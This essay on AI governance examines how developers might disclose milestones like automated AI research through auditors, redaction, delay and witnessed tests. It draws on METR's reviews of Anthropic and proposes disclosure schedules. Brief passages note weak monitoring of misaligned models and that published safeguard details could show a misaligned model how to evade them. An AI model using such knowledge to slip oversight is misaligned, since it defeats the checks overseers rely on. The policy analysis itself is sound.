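In the 1990s the United States made it fairly easy to export many encryption products with keys of up to 40 bits, and later raised the limit to 56. The National Security Agency didn't say which codes it could break, and exporters could follow the rule without knowing, by checking the key length. The limit still revealed something about the agency's abilities, since people suspected that it could break whatever it let out of the country. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine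 for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days, which made it clear that a government could do the same.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on how fast chips exchange data (600 gigabytes a second). Officials could publish these limits without revealing the intelligence behind them, but chipmakers could then design chips to stay under them. Nvidia soon offered China a version of its leading chip with the data rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and a year later the department dropped the data-rate limit when it rewrote the rule.

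A seller can measure key length or chip speed before a sale, and neither changes much afterwards. Both are also fairly good indicators of what worries the government. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used in training, which California and the European Union already use as a trigger. A developer can calculate it in advance, but it is a weaker indicator of the danger. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, so a government watching only that number would have missed the acceleration.

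A capability score tracks the danger more closely but makes a poor fixed threshold, because developers can train towards a published test and models soon reach the maximum score. A government could instead do what exam boards do and publish the syllabus, the pass mark and some sample questions while keeping the real questions secret. Developers could estimate their results from the samples, but their estimates would be inaccurate if the real test were much harder or easier, and only someone who had seen both could tell.

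A company that sets its own trigger can also change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its changes. The new threshold may well be better, but outsiders comparing this year's answer with last year's would have to notice that the two were based on different thresholds.

### When an auditor sees more than the public

One might expect redaction to make a report vaguer without changing its overall message. The experience of METR's reviewers suggests otherwise.

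Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of that version could have been too reassured. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, so the public at least learned that the missing examples made the company's monitoring look worse.

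METR next studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, a question closely related to the milestone of automated research. For about 11 weeks, its researchers examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that AI was responsible for most of the speedup, although it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. They also saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress in the next 12 months.

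METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

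That is a good reason to withhold technical content, but it doesn't fully cover what Anthropic removed. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of the acceleration, which are progress information. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the analysis of bottlenecks was missing too. That analysis could plausibly have contained both kinds of information, since an explanation of why a company won't run short of data may reveal where it gets the data.

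METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This safeguard takes little effort, and it would be more useful if auditors also routinely said whether the hidden evidence made things look better or worse, which they can do without revealing any of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

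The public still has to trust the auditor. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access, and Anthropic turned down a few of its requests for data. In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, with the right to publish without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the company may still redact areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The acceleration study began before this arrangement and was separate from it. If Anthropic keeps to that short list, it will be harder for the company to remove a figure only because it might interest a competitor.

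### Delay

By delaying disclosure, a developer can keep news private while it is most useful to rivals or attackers and still give the public a full account later. Anthropic's partners used the weeks before the Mythos announcement this way, and a developer might use a month to secure its weights.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators before the public for only one item, the family to which an internal model belongs. The public would be told after a "short delay", whose length they don't specify. For other sensitive facts, they mostly vary who is told and in how much detail. The table condenses their list of what developers should disclose, with the harms they expect and their remedies.

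| Category | What the developer would disclose | Possible harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model's family, its scores on a few tests of AI research, its share of internal computation, how far it differs from public models | Reveals strategy or a new training run, or prompts rivals to speed up | Summaries for the public, with model family and raw computing figures going to auditors or regulators |
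| Usage | Its tasks, how long it works without human steering, how much of its work on training systems an expert reviews | Reveals workflows and new uses | General descriptions for the public, with details for trusted third parties |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, stress tests, scores on tests for misalignment | Shows attackers, or a misaligned model, how to avoid the safeguards | Redacted accounts for the public, with documents sent securely to auditors |
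| Governance | Banned uses, staff policies, planned responses to bad behaviour, who has access | Embarrasses the company, or gives others an excuse to do no better | Summaries for the public and confidential reviews |

Charnock and colleagues worry most about competitive harm from the computing figures. If a company saw a rival move a large share of its chips to internal research, it might feel compelled to do the same. Their main worry about test scores is the cost of running the tests. This seems inconsistent, because a score showing that a rival's model can do most AI research would surely alarm a company at least as much as a shift in the rival's chip use.

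They pick four disclosures for companies unwilling to make the full set: which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how far internal models differ from public ones, which safety measures apply, and what share of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews. Only the difference between internal and public models is directly about capability. The share of changes reviewed may reveal nearly as much, since a company whose experts review only one change in twenty has presumably handed much of the work to AI.

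Reports would come every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changed significantly. The company itself would have to notice the change and admit that it was significant. If it didn't, a milestone reached just after one report would go unreported for almost 90 days, and the average wait would be 45. Writing the report also takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August. Those 30 days bring the average wait to 75. At 1.9 times the old pace, a 75-day delay that seemed harmless in 2025 now hides as much progress as models used to make in about 140 days.

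Delaying disclosure until release is riskier, because a company may never release the model. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and that one of them, codenamed Model 2, had finished training in July. Anthropic did mention Model 2 in its August report, but a rule that tied disclosure to release would have let the company say nothing about it even in November. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos, but that argument fails once the internal models are included. Setting a date for disclosure avoids this problem, but the date may arrive before the company has fixed a dangerous flaw, so a sensible rule might set a date and require the company to justify any extension to a regulator.

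### Proof

Some claims come with evidence that anyone can check, such as a mathematical proof or the hashes that Anthropic published for unfixed software flaws. A claim to have automated AI research is harder to prove this way, because the best evidence that a model does a company's research is the research itself, which is the technical content the company wants to protect. Outsiders therefore need evidence of the ability that doesn't come from the company's own projects.

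In a witnessed test, an auditor writes new research tasks unrelated to the company's plans, watches the model attempt them on the company's computers, and publishes only the result. Using more tasks makes a misleadingly high score less likely. A model that can solve half of all such tasks has about a 25% chance of solving at least 60% of a set of 20 by luck, but only about a 3% chance with a set of 100. An auditor who saw a score of 60 or more out of 100 could therefore tell the public with reasonable confidence that the model can solve more than half of such tasks.

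This test is hard to make realistic. Writing and grading 100 week-long research problems would take an auditor months, but shorter problems may not resemble the work the model is supposed to have taken over. The test also fails if the company has seen the problems in advance or if its staff secretly help the model.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a witness in the room. It lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds a red ball and a green ball that otherwise look alike, and a witness wants to prove that their colours differ without saying which is which. The judge hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The witness then says whether they were swapped. A witness who couldn't see the difference would guess right half the time, and would have about a one in a million chance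 of being right 20 times in a row.

Cryptographers can construct similar proofs about computer programs. A developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and then prove that the model with that hash scored above 50% on a given test, without revealing the weights. For a frontier model, this would take far more computing power than running the test, so witnessed tests look more practical for now. The proof would also cover only the calculation, not whether the test was a good measure of research, whether the developer had kept the questions out of the training data, or whether it had a stronger model elsewhere. A hidden stronger model would matter a great deal if a state had promised to stay below a limit, though it would matter little if a company were only announcing a milestone.

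### One milestone, two combinations

Suppose again that on 1 March 2027 a California developer finds that an unreleased model does 80% of the developer's AI research. The developer releases the model on 1 October, keeps the training method secret throughout, and can choose between two plans.

Under the early plan, regulators and auditors learn of progress immediately. The public learns only a range, checked by an auditor, two months later. Under the late plan, a few officials get the company's exact figure, nobody outside the company tests the model, and the public isn't told until the release.

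| Month | Early plan | Late plan |
|---|---|---|
| March | CAISI and California's regulator learn the 80% figure. An auditor starts work. | A few White House officials learn the 80% figure. |
| April | The auditor's model test ends with 71 of 100 tasks solved. CAISI, the UK AISI and cleared legislators see the score. | No one new learns anything. |
| May | The public, rivals and foreign governments learn that the model does between half and three-quarters of such tasks, and that an auditor watched the test. | The leaders of the congressional intelligence committees hear the 80% figure in a closed briefing. |
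| June | Legislators can question the company in public. | California's regulator gets a confidential risk summary, which may not mention the figure. |
| July | The auditor begins a second test. | A rumour reaches the press. The company declines to comment, and rivals can't tell whether the rumour is true. |
| August | The public learns that the model now solves more than three-quarters of the tasks. | No one new learns anything officially. |
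| September | Allied institutes test the version intended for release. | Officials prepare for the release using the company's figures. |
| October | The public learns the exact scores and can try the model. | The public and allied institutes learn the March figure and can try the model for the first time. |

The early plan gives rivals confirmed news five months sooner. That helps them more if they doubted that anyone could automate AI research, and probably few of the leading ones did after METR's November report. A foreign finance ministry might still have needed convincing. The plan also costs money, and 71 solved tasks are only a rough guide to a company's actual research.

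The late plan keeps the secret better in April than in July. Once the rumour is out, rivals have some reason to speed up, the public has no reliable information, and the officials can't correct the story without confirming it. By October the March figure is also badly out of date. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a developer working at a similar pace might have trained several successors by then.

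The officials in the late plan also can't check what the 80% measures, because they have only the company's word for it. They could have a handful of auditors run the same 100 tasks in April and report to them privately, which would share the secret with about six more people without telling the public.
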